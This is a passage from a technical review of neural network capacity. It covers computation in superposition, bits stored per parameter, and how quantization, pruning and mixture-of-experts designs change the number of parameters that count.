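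The formula is also not a strict limit, because it assumes that different ANDs never share a positive weight. If the signs in a layer of 32 neurons were random, each AND would have about one code neuron, however many ANDs there were. Sharing matters even more for two-input ANDs, since a neuron with 16 positive weights covers 120 pairs of inputs. Adler and colleagues report that networks can handle many more two-input ANDs than longer ones.

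Training also left some capacity unused. About half of the neurons in the single-output networks had negative output weights, apparently many more than necessary. The researchers trained a 32-neuron network with three outputs, each with eight ANDs of its own. Only three or four neurons had negative weights to every output, and the network still got all three answers right on 95 per cent of test inputs. With four outputs, or 32 ANDs in total, the error rate rose to about a third.

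### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

A separate series of experiments began with a network that seemed to compute twice as many functions as it had neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) gave the network 100 inputs, each zero on 99 per cent of examples and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection, which bypasses the neurons, supplied x, so the 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLUs, which are the features in this task.

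The researchers compared the network with a baseline that gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the squared error averages 1/6, because ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 for positive inputs and is 0 for negative ones. The average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, according to a forum version of a later paper by Bhagat and colleagues.

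The network also treated all 100 inputs about equally. An input of 1 produced an output of about 1.6, where the correct value was 2. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. They had built the network to test a way of splitting parameters into separate mechanisms.

The improvement turned out to come from the residual connection. The network first assigned each input a fixed random direction in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection added a little of every other input to each output. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the task was equivalent to removing the connection and training the 50 neurons to produce

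y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is now the list of all 100 inputs and M is a table of small numbers that mixes them.

They tested the role of the mixing in several ways:

- Without mixing (M = 0), the trained network did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs.
- With random mixing of increasing strength, the loss at first fell almost linearly. It was lowest when the entries of M had a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose again.
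- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline or higher. The mixing had therefore not merely helped training to find a solution that would also work without it.
- The neurons read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by M.

It may seem odd that an additional task lowers the loss, but a rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that only one input is active and that no input weight is negative, which is nearly true of the trained network. The layer then gives zero for a negative input, and for a positive one it acts as a linear map through 50 neurons. The target for a positive input is x + Mx. Without mixing, this target is equally large in all 100 dimensions, so 50 neurons miss half of it. Mixing makes the target larger in some directions and smaller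 in others, and the neurons can cover the 50 largest. For a symmetric random M with entries of typical size σ, the loss is then about

(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)/6.

This equals 0.083 without mixing and falls to a minimum of 0.063 when σ is about 0.028. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.032, so the original network had nearly the best amount of mixing. For that network, the same calculation gives an output of about 1.6 for an input of 1, as observed. The loss can therefore be below the baseline even when the neurons compute no more than 50 ReLUs.

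Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained weights. The layer they built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs, without error bars.

### Changing the loss

Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the original experiment, suggested changing the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the 50 neurons to reduce the fourth power of the error instead of its square. An error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as 100 errors of 0.1, but as much to the fourth-power loss as 10,000 of them. The new loss therefore penalizes ignoring a function completely far more than making small errors on every function.

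With squared error, the network computed 50 functions and ignored the other 50, while with the fourth power it computed all 100 about equally well. The researchers measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 per-function errors by their mean, which gives 1 if half the errors are zero and the other half are equal. The ratio was 0.999 with squared error and about 0.03 with the fourth power. It was below 0.05 for every other exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8, and hardly changed across repeated runs. Measured by the fourth power, the one-neuron-per-function baseline had 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding the best constant to the ignored outputs only reduced this to 26 times.

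Each input has large positive weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons and small negative weights to the rest, and 10 to 12 inputs share each neuron. The readout of each function relies on essentially the same neurons to which its input has large positive weights.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activations that one input produced on its code neurons to the code neurons of another input. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the largest output was the second input's. They also replaced the trained weights with a version that kept the codes but had only three adjustable numbers: one for weights inside a code, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the readout. The loss rose by only 13 per cent. With a carefully spaced code of their own design, the loss was 12 per cent above the trained network's.

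The computation is approximate because the outputs are only about 81 per cent of their correct size. Smaller outputs reduce the interference that active inputs cause in the outputs for inactive inputs.

In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) found similar codes in a small network that had to indicate which inputs were active. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each item by marking several positions in a shared list. The network behaves much like a Bloom filter, though Gibson does not have a complete explanation of its weights.

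The two losses led to very different feature counts from the same 10,000 weights, so no estimate based on size alone could have been right for both. The task is also a weak test of the parameter limit, because every network has to compute the same 100 functions in the same order, so specifying them takes no bits, as with the all-pairs layer. Three numbers and almost any well-spaced code give nearly the same performance as the trained weights, so most of the information in those weights is unnecessary.

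### Learning every pairwise AND

Adam Newgas studied the all-pairs task in *Compressed Computation*. The networks had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and had to output the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs. A hidden layer of 20 to 10,000 neurons fed a trained linear readout. True ANDs are rare, so Newgas gave the three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two active inputs, equal total weight in the loss.

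Training produced a different solution from the construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, where each neuron has nonzero weights on only a small random selection of inputs. In the trained layer, every neuron had a substantial weight on every input. Each neuron's weights took roughly two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

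The neurons fall into four groups according to their weights for any two inputs, such as French and dog. The table gives their activations when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only French positive | Only dog positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
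| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The readout averages over many neurons in each group to reduce the noise from other inputs. Every neuron therefore contributes to every AND. Training produced this arrangement even when the layer had more than 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own.

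Newgas estimates that the noise in each result has a variance proportional to k²/n for the learned solution and k/(√n log² m) for the theoretical one, where k is the number of active inputs, n the number of neurons and m the number of inputs. The learned solution is better if k grows more slowly than √n/log² m. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, √n/log² m is about 0.7 (using base-2 logarithms), but the networks had three active inputs, so the growth rates alone don't explain why networks of this size learned that solution. Another likely cause is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training. It favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

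The solution broke down when about ten or more inputs were active. Some networks, especially those with narrow layers, merely added the two inputs of each pair and multiplied the sum by 0.4. In others, the first layer hardly changed from its random starting values, and almost all the learning happened in the readout. Even with three active inputs, networks with a fixed random first layer learned a similar pattern of readouts. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor, so much of the apparent computation did not depend on training the first layer.

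### Parameters per feature

The table below compares the number of trained parameters with the number of features in these experiments. For the four-input ANDs, it gives the approximate number at which errors began.

| Task | Neurons | Parameters | Features | Parameters per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-input ANDs | 16 | 545 | 16 | 34 |
| Four-input ANDs | 32 | 1,089 | 32 | 34 |
| Four-input ANDs | 64 | 2,177 | 64 | 34 |
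| ReLUs, squared error | 50 | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
| ReLUs, fourth power | 50 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| ReLUs, fourth power | 500 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| All pairwise ANDs | 20 | 212,000 | 4,950 | 43 |
| All pairwise ANDs | 10,000 | 101 million | 4,950 | 20,000 |

Most of these ratios reflect the researchers' choices. In the ReLU and all-pairs experiments, they fixed the number of functions in advance rather than increasing it until the network failed. For the network with 1,000 ReLUs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only that the errors were spread evenly. Adding neurons to the all-pairs networks made the same 4,950 results more accurate. Newgas estimates that the noise variance is 500 times as high with 20 neurons as with 10,000, so the number of features those networks compute depends on how much error one accepts.

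Of the experiments here, only those on four-input ANDs varied both the size of the network and the number of features to find where errors began. The constant ratio of 34 is consistent with using parameter count as an estimator, but neuron count predicts the results equally well because, with the number of inputs fixed at 32, parameters grow in direct proportion to neurons. The largest formulas also had only 64 ANDs, so the limit for the widest network is at the very edge of the tested range.

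These networks were far below the information limit when errors began. Specifying which 32 four-input ANDs a network computes from 32 inputs takes about 367 bits, or a third of a bit for each of its 1,089 parameters. The values for the other two sizes are similar. If parameters are stored at 16-bit precision, errors began at about 2 per cent of the limit from the counting argument.

A better test would increase the number of inputs along with the number of neurons, so that doubling the width quadrupled the parameters. At each size, researchers would add independently chosen features until the error rate passed a fixed threshold. If the number of features quadrupled, parameter count would be the better predictor, and if it only doubled, neuron count would be. The result might still depend on the loss function, so researchers would need to run the test with more than one.

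## Measurements of how many bits a parameter stores

The lower limit that Adler and Shavit proved is measured in bits, so turning a parameter count into a cap on features requires knowing how many bits a parameter can hold. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, but training may be unable to use them all. Researchers measure the usable amount by training language models on random data. No rule predicts random data, so a model can do better than chance only by storing information about the data in its parameters. Most results lie between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

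### Synthetic biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used a program to write short biographies of invented people from a stock of English sentence templates. The program gave each person a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying one of 300 possible universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All of a person's details except the name take 47.6 bits together.

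A model that has learned nothing about someone's university gives each of the 300 possible universities a probability of 1/300, which leaves about 8.2 bits of uncertainty. If training raises the probability of the right one to 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored about 7.2 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these reductions over all the names and details, ignoring the other words in the sentences. They also proved that the parameters must contain at least roughly this many bits, on average over random sets of biographies. Like Adler and Shavit's limit, this one is not guaranteed to hold for any particular data set.

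They trained models based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, capacity peaked at between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, for both narrow and wide models. Models learned the facts almost perfectly when storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half, though models filled to capacity were somewhat less accurate.

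A rate that stays this steady over a 500-fold range of sizes is what one would need to estimate a model's contents from its parameter count. It applies to stored facts, however, and only if the training data contain enough of them to fill the model. The rate also depends on how the model was trained and stored, as these approximate peak values show:

| Training and model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
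| Each fact 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| Each fact 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Each fact 1,000 times, 32 experts per layer | 1.5 |
| Each fact 100 times | 1 |
| Each fact 100 times, 32 experts per layer | 0.7 |
| Each fact 100 times, among seven times as much unhelpful text | 0.05 |

Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits. At 8 bits, the models kept all of their knowledge and stored about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. At 4 bits, they lost about two thirds of that knowledge, although training with 4-bit weights from the start might give a better result.

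In the mixture-of-experts models, each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer made of ordinary neurons, is replaced with 32 smaller networks called experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) goes to only one or two experts, so it uses about 8.8 per cent of the model's parameters. Yet capacity per parameter, counting all the parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than in ordinary models. Counting only the parameters each token uses would give about 17 bits per parameter, far above the rate in ordinary models. Total parameter count is therefore the better guide to how much such a model can store.

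The unhelpful text in the last row described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. This text reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography limited the reduction to a factor of two. Extra text that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did not reduce the capacity. Two models of the same size can therefore hold very different amounts of useful knowledge, depending on what else was in their training text.

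### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 random tokens instead of English text. The tokens came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to specify and each string takes 704. For each model, the researchers increased the number of strings until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

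That maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers, and is usually summarized as about 3.6. The models trained on random strings had only about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The study also included models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers used the largest ones for a different test, predicting how easily one can tell whether a given text was in the training data. Applying the 3.6 figure to models with billions of parameters is therefore an extrapolation.

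Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity by only 9 per cent. Together with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for 8-bit weights, this suggests that training can use far less than the theoretical limit of Pb bits. Above about 8 bits, P alone predicts capacity better than Pb does.

Memorization is harder to measure in ordinary text because a model can predict a sentence well without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that can state the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it may have memorized from its training text or calculated. They separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model trained on much more text. If encoding a sentence takes 100 bits with the reference model's predictions and 60 with the trained model's, the 40 bits saved count as memorization. What the reference model can also predict counts as generalization, or knowledge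 of patterns that hold beyond the training examples. Random strings have no such patterns, so everything a model stores about them is memorization.

Models trained on ordinary text memorized more as the amount of text grew, until the data exceeded their capacity. With still more text, they memorized less about each training example and became better at predicting new text, possibly because a model without room to store every text separately has to rely on patterns that many texts share.

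### Why the figures differ

Models stored nearly twice as many bits per parameter when trained on random strings as when trained on biographies, and longer training may be part of the reason. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store the equivalent of about 36,000 strings, and in a data set of that size, each string would appear about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 1,000 times. When Morris and colleagues used 4 million strings, each appeared about 500 times, and one of their models stored roughly 18 per cent less than it did with smaller data sets; with 8 million strings and about 250 repetitions, it stored roughly 45 per cent less.

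Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string test on a model with 2.2 million parameters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the number was still rising slightly.

The two measurements also count different things. A model trained on biographies has to handle English and many wordings of the same fact, but only the facts are counted. A model trained on random strings only has to continue each string exactly as it appeared, and every token is counted. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap each cause explains.

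Other experiments show that neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter is a universal constant. Tan and colleagues also measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one in the attention layers stored 2.03. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that had to memorize random labels for short inputs.

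Despite this variation, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the biography test to compare models that reuse their layers, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) relies on a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to infer the undisclosed sizes of models.

### Width that grows only logarithmically

One set of experiments seems to contradict any fixed rate. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the smallest width n at which a model could learn every fact in a set of N, and the results closely followed

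n = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

When the number of facts grew 32-fold, from 1,560 to 49,920, the necessary width grew only from about 10 to 19. If all the parameters were in square layers, their number would have grown less than fourfold.

However, most of the parameters are in the embedding table, the transformer's first layer, which holds a row of n adjustable numbers for each token. In this experiment each entity, such as Paris or France, was its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. The largest model had about 316,000 parameters in the table and only 4,617 in the rest of the network.

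The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold at most 148,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. Dividing the total by all of the parameters, including the table's, gives 2.18 bits per parameter. The rate stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest data sets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Smaller data sets gave lower rates.

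A fixed number of bits per parameter also predicts that the required width n grows with the logarithm of the number of entities, E. Each new entity adds three facts, and the answer to each is one of the E entities, so the model must store 3 log₂ E more bits. Each new entity also adds a row of n parameters. At 2.2 bits per parameter, n must be about 1.4 log₂ E. For the 16,640 entities in the largest data set, this gives a width of 19, the same as in the experiment.

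Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities, so that each one took part in more facts. The table then had fewer rows, and the model had to be wider. The last two columns follow from the widths they measured:

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 99% | 2.2 |
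| 3,072 | 3 | 15 | 94% | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 56% | 2.1 |
| 144 | 64 | 46 | 27% | 1.8 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 26% | 1.8 |

For the same number of facts, the necessary width varied almost eightfold, but the rate per parameter varied by only about 20 per cent. The rate hardly depended on whether the parameters were in the table or in the rest of the network. Depth also had little effect on the rate. With the width fixed at 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the largest number of facts from 730 to 4,850, less than sevenfold, but the rate over all parameters was about 2 bits in both cases.

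Basareh and colleagues' figures for all parameters do not support their suggestion that large language models may be able to hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates implied. A language model normally has a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot add a row to its embedding table for every new person or place and has to store most new facts outside that table.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how such a narrow network can retrieve the facts. In their design, each person's row in the table contains the answers to every question about that person, such as birthplace and occupation, and the feed-forward layer only selects the relevant answer. They note that this network has about as many parameters in total as one that stores the facts in its layers. When they fixed the table at random values, so that it could not store any facts, the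 necessary width grew as a power of the number of facts instead of as the logarithm of that number.

The logarithmic result also depended on careful tuning of the training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the number of examples per step, the width needed grew roughly as N^0.75. Tuning also mattered for facts that follow from other facts. If one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true, so half of such facts take no extra bits. Models could store these facts with less width than random facts after a thorough search for training settings, but needed the same width after the limited search, so training can use parameters to store facts that a rule would supply.

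### From bits to features

At 3.6 bits each, one billion parameters hold 3.6 billion bits. Adler and Shavit's counting formula gives a minimum of log₂(m′!) bits for outputting m′ pairwise ANDs in a chosen order. For 140 million ANDs, the minimum is about 3.6 billion bits, or 25.6 bits per AND, so one billion parameters could hold enough bits for about one AND per seven parameters.

This figure assumes that the list of pairs is always the same, as it is when the network computes every pair of about 16,800 input features. Other assumptions give different answers, as does the rate of 2 bits from the biographies:

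| What the parameters must specify | ANDs at 3.6 bits per parameter | ANDs at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of a fixed list | 140 million | 81 million |
| The pairs and their order, with as many inputs as outputs | 70 million | 40 million |
| The pairs but not their order, with as many inputs as outputs | 130 million | 75 million |
| Which half of all possible pairs to compute, in any order | 1.8 billion | 1 billion |

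The estimates for a billion parameters range from 40 million to 1.8 billion ANDs. They only convert a measured amount of storage into the units used in the proofs. They don't count the features in a real model or show that a network with a billion parameters could compute that many ANDs.

The conversion assumes that a network can use its parameters as efficiently for computing as for storing facts. The tiny networks trained to detect four-input ANDs began to fail when the task required about a third of a bit per parameter, less than a tenth of the rate for random strings. Larger networks may do better, but this kind of measurement is more relevant because it concerns features that the network has to compute.

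Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model on one set of random facts, froze its feed-forward layer and replaced the facts with new ones by rewriting the embedding table. Without further training, the model correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. The stored facts were completely different, but the feed-forward layer still did the same job, selecting the relevant answer. The number of bits in the table is therefore a poor guide to how many different operations the network performs.

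Real features also vary in how many bits they take to specify. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a feature that detects one particular word takes about 17 bits, and one that detects any of 1,000 unrelated words takes about 8,100. The 3.6 billion bits would be enough for about 220 million features of the first kind or about 440,000 of the second. For most features of interest, such as whether a text is in French, the number of bits is unknown.

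Such features are also largely missing from these measurements. Recognizing French helps a model with texts it has never seen, so it counts as what Morris and colleagues call generalization, which their method deliberately excludes. In a model trained on ordinary text, general patterns and memorized details share parameters, and we cannot infer from the capacity for random strings how training divides the space between them.

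A model may also leave much of its capacity unused. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around at a fixed prime as hours do on a clock. A model can memorize the training examples or learn the general rule. Some models had more than enough estimated capacity to memorize all the examples, yet learned the rule without memorizing them first. They attribute this to speed, since models of that size took longer to memorize an equivalent amount of random data than to learn the rule.

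Tan and colleagues found a similar difference between training methods. They trained the same adapter to do three-digit addition, either on correct answers or by rewarding it for producing them. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on correct answers stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples.

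## Experiments with pruning, quantization, experts and reused weights

If a trained model leaves much of its capacity unused, engineers should be able to shrink it with little loss of performance. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Adler and Shavit say their lower limit applies to all these methods. Some designs instead change how often a model uses its weights. A mixture of experts uses only some of them for each token, while a looped model uses the same ones several times. Researchers can compare such models to find out which way of counting parameters best predicts what a model can do.

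### How far the lower limit restricts compression

The counting argument also applies to compressed models, because they too are strings of parameters. If a compression method has to preserve a million pairwise ANDs in any chosen order, nearly all of its compressed files need about 18.5 million bits or more, whether it stores them as many coarse weights or fewer precise ones. The same limit applies to distillation, because the smaller model must also encode the order.

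This limit can be very low. The layer of 80,000 neurons in the earlier example uses 6.4 billion weights to compute a million ANDs, so the limit only rules out compressing it below about 0.003 bits per weight.

The limit also does not determine how far a particular trained model can be compressed, so researchers have to find that out by experiment. The theorem covers almost all functions in a family, but the model may have learned one of the exceptions, such as computing every possible pairwise AND. Engineers also rarely need the compressed model to compute exactly the same function. They accept one that predicts ordinary text about as well, even if it fails on some rare inputs.

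### Effective parameter count

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, trained language models with compressed weights from the start. They then calculated how large an uncompressed model would have to be to predict text equally well. Their results fit the formula

loss = A/(P × eff)^α + B/D^β + E,

where D is the amount of training text and A, B, E, α and β are constants. The multiplier eff is 1 for ordinary 16-bit weights, and P × eff is the effective parameter count. The last column below compares the bits needed for the weights, including the positions of the nonzero ones, with those of the uncompressed model.

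| Compression | Effective parameters per original parameter | Share of original bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 25% |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 12.5% |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 6% |
| Half the weights zero | 0.871 | 56% |
| Three quarters of the weights zero | 0.622 | 30% |

A model with 1-bit weights was measured to be equivalent to a 16-bit model with nearly half as many parameters. The parameter count P therefore overestimates its effective size by a factor of about two. The total number of bits, Pb, underestimates it by a factor of about seven, because it predicts equivalence to a model one sixteenth as large. With 4-bit weights, P is off by only 8 per cent.

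Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger loss at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights only after training. Frantar and colleagues rounded them at every training step, so the models could adapt. The two experiments also measured different things, and models that predict text equally well don't necessarily store the same amount. A 16-bit parameter can store about 3.6 bits of random strings. If the 0.466 ratio between 1-bit and 16-bit parameters also applied to storage, a 1-bit parameter would store about 1.7 bits, which is impossible.

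The precision of the activations also matters. When Frantar and colleagues rounded both weights and activations, the multiplier was 0.857 at 8 bits, 0.747 at 4, 0.289 at 2 and 0.067 at 1. A model with 1-bit weights therefore had seven times as many effective parameters with precise activations as with 1-bit activations, although P and b were the same. This difference cannot be predicted from the parameters alone.

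When three quarters of the weights were zero, each remaining weight was equivalent to about 2.5 weights in a dense model. Training chose which weights to keep, and their positions can carry up to 3.2 bits of information per remaining weight. Counting only the nonzero weights therefore underestimates a sparse model's capacity.

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, found that they could predict a number format's multiplier from how accurately the format reproduces random numbers from a bell curve, without training a series of models for each format. They also found that when a model is compressed in two ways, multiplying the separate multipliers gives the combined one, except at extreme settings. With the figures above, this gives a multiplier of about 0.80 for a model with half its weights at zero and the rest at 4 bits. Such a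 model needs about three bits per original weight instead of 16.

Better training can raise the multiplier without changing the number of weights. Panferov and colleagues kept updating some of the pruned weights during training, which raised the effective count by more than 20 per cent at some levels of weight sparsity. Their models had only 30 million to 200 million parameters, so these values may not hold for much larger models.

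If a model loses weights gradually during training, its final size can be misleading. *The Journey Matters* (2025) proposes using the average parameter count over training, which puts sparse and dense models on the same scaling law. A model that shrinks steadily from a billion parameters to 200 million would count as having 600 million.

Pruning a finished model is a different problem, because the remaining weights have already been trained. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025) studied ten models with 1.3 billion to 30 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion. They could predict a model's performance after pruning from its original performance and the share of weights removed, with an average error below 7 per cent. They also identified thresholds beyond which recovering the lost performance was infeasible. The coefficients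 varied with the task and the pruning method, so the share of parameters that a model can spare depends on both.

### What easily removed weights imply

Parameter count is less reliable as an absolute estimate when engineers can remove many of a model's weights with little loss in performance. If a model works almost as well with half its weights, an estimate of one feature per hundred parameters gives two different answers for nearly the same model.

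Parameter counts may still work for comparing models, because if half of every model's weights can be removed, halving all the counts leaves their ratios unchanged. Frantar and colleagues assume in their formula that the multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the model or the amount of training text. The formula fit well across sizes, and multipliers from the original experiments still predicted the results when they doubled the amount of text in two of the settings. But a comparison between a 16-bit model and a heavily pruned one needs a correction, and the right correction depends on how each was trained.

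Pruning can also remove many features while raising the loss only slightly. If each feature improves the prediction of one token in a million by one bit, losing a thousand of them would raise the average loss by only a thousandth of a bit per token. Pruning can also remove many weights without removing any features. In Adler and Shavit's design, the readout of an AND averages over about 20 neurons, so it would usually still work after losing one. Pruning experiments measure how much a model's performance depends on its weights, and estimating the number of features would require checking the features themselves.

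### More neurons with the same number of weights

Pruning changes the number of nonzero weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, including Adler and Shavit, kept that number fixed and changed the number of neurons instead.

The researchers started with a trained layer in which every neuron received every input. To double the number of neurons, they replaced each neuron with two, gave each new neuron half of the old neuron's inputs, and copied the old neuron's output weights to both. The copying added a few weights, so they deleted an equal number of the smallest weights. They then continued training the original and expanded networks in the same way.

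One task was to report whether any of eight ANDs, each with its own four inputs, was true. The original network had eight neurons and 264 weights, not counting biases, and was right on 78.7 per cent of test inputs. Expanding it to 16 neurons with the same number of nonzero weights raised accuracy to 88.7 per cent when the inputs were divided at random, and to 99.4 per cent when the researchers kept the four inputs of each AND together.

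The improvement is consistent with less interference. In the original layer, every neuron receives the inputs of every AND. After a random split, a new neuron receives a particular input about half the time, so the chance that it receives all eight inputs of two given ANDs is about 1/256. Since there are twice as many neurons, the expected number of such overlaps falls by a factor of 128. But random splitting can also separate the inputs of a single AND. If the split is independent for each of the eight neurons, about 43 per cent of the ANDs have no neuron that receives all four of their inputs. This may be one reason why keeping the inputs together worked so much better.

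In the split that kept inputs together, the positions of the zeros also helped by giving the network information about the task, because the researchers used their knowledge of which inputs belonged to which AND. Random positions carry no such information, but they still raised accuracy by ten percentage points. In another test, networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when their sets of inputs overlapped than when the sets were separate. Adding neurons was therefore not enough without reducing the overlap.

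The effect also appeared in image recognition, where the true features are unknown. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, Kong and colleagues divided each of 32 neurons into four at random. The resulting network was as accurate as a dense network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The gains shrank as the networks grew wider, unless the number of classes grew as well.

Networks with equal numbers of nonzero weights can therefore differ in how well they keep features apart. On the photographs, however, the correction to the parameter count was only about 20 per cent. The experiments used small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, and none were transformers. The number of nonzero weights stayed the same only because the weights were sparse. A dense layer with 16 neurons and 32 inputs would have 512 input weights, twice as many as the original.

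### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which includes every expert, and an active count, which includes only the weights used to process each token. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

The number of weights a model stores and the number it uses per token can change independently. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a version of GLM-4.7-Flash that keeps 48 of its 64 experts. Removing the other 16 reduces storage, but each token still goes to the same number of full-sized experts, so the number of expert weights used per token stays the same.

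Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, tested which abilities are predicted by the total parameter count and which by the number of parameters active for each token. They trained models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. In the models of width 1,024 with two active experts, the experts had between 0.8 billion and 26 billion weights in total, but each token used only about 200 million of them.

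Adding experts steadily improved results on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense that the researchers also class as memorization. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy rose at first as experts were added and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting their training text. Among models that predicted the training text equally well, those with more experts active did better at math. Results on programming tests were similar.

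Total parameters predict knowledge, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for stored facts. Reasoning also depends on active parameters, but they don't predict it on their own. GSM8K accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for the amount of text used. Larger models may have had too little text to train each expert, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the best design might have more experts if there were more text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, which also suggests that a shortage of text partly explains the drop in accuracy.

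The researchers then tried to fix the weaker reasoning of models with too many experts. They trained the models further by rewarding correct answers and, separately, took the most common of 128 answers to each problem. Both methods raised accuracy, but these models still did worse than those with fewer experts.

Models with the same total number of parameters can also differ in how much computation they do. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives formulas for total and active parameters, in which every token uses the attention weights but only a share of the experts. If one expert in eight is active, each expert has 3n² weights and attention has 4n², a token uses 25 per cent of all the parameters with 8 experts and 14 per cent with 64. At the same total size, the model with 64 experts therefore has fewer active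 parameters, and the paper attributes its worse performance to this.

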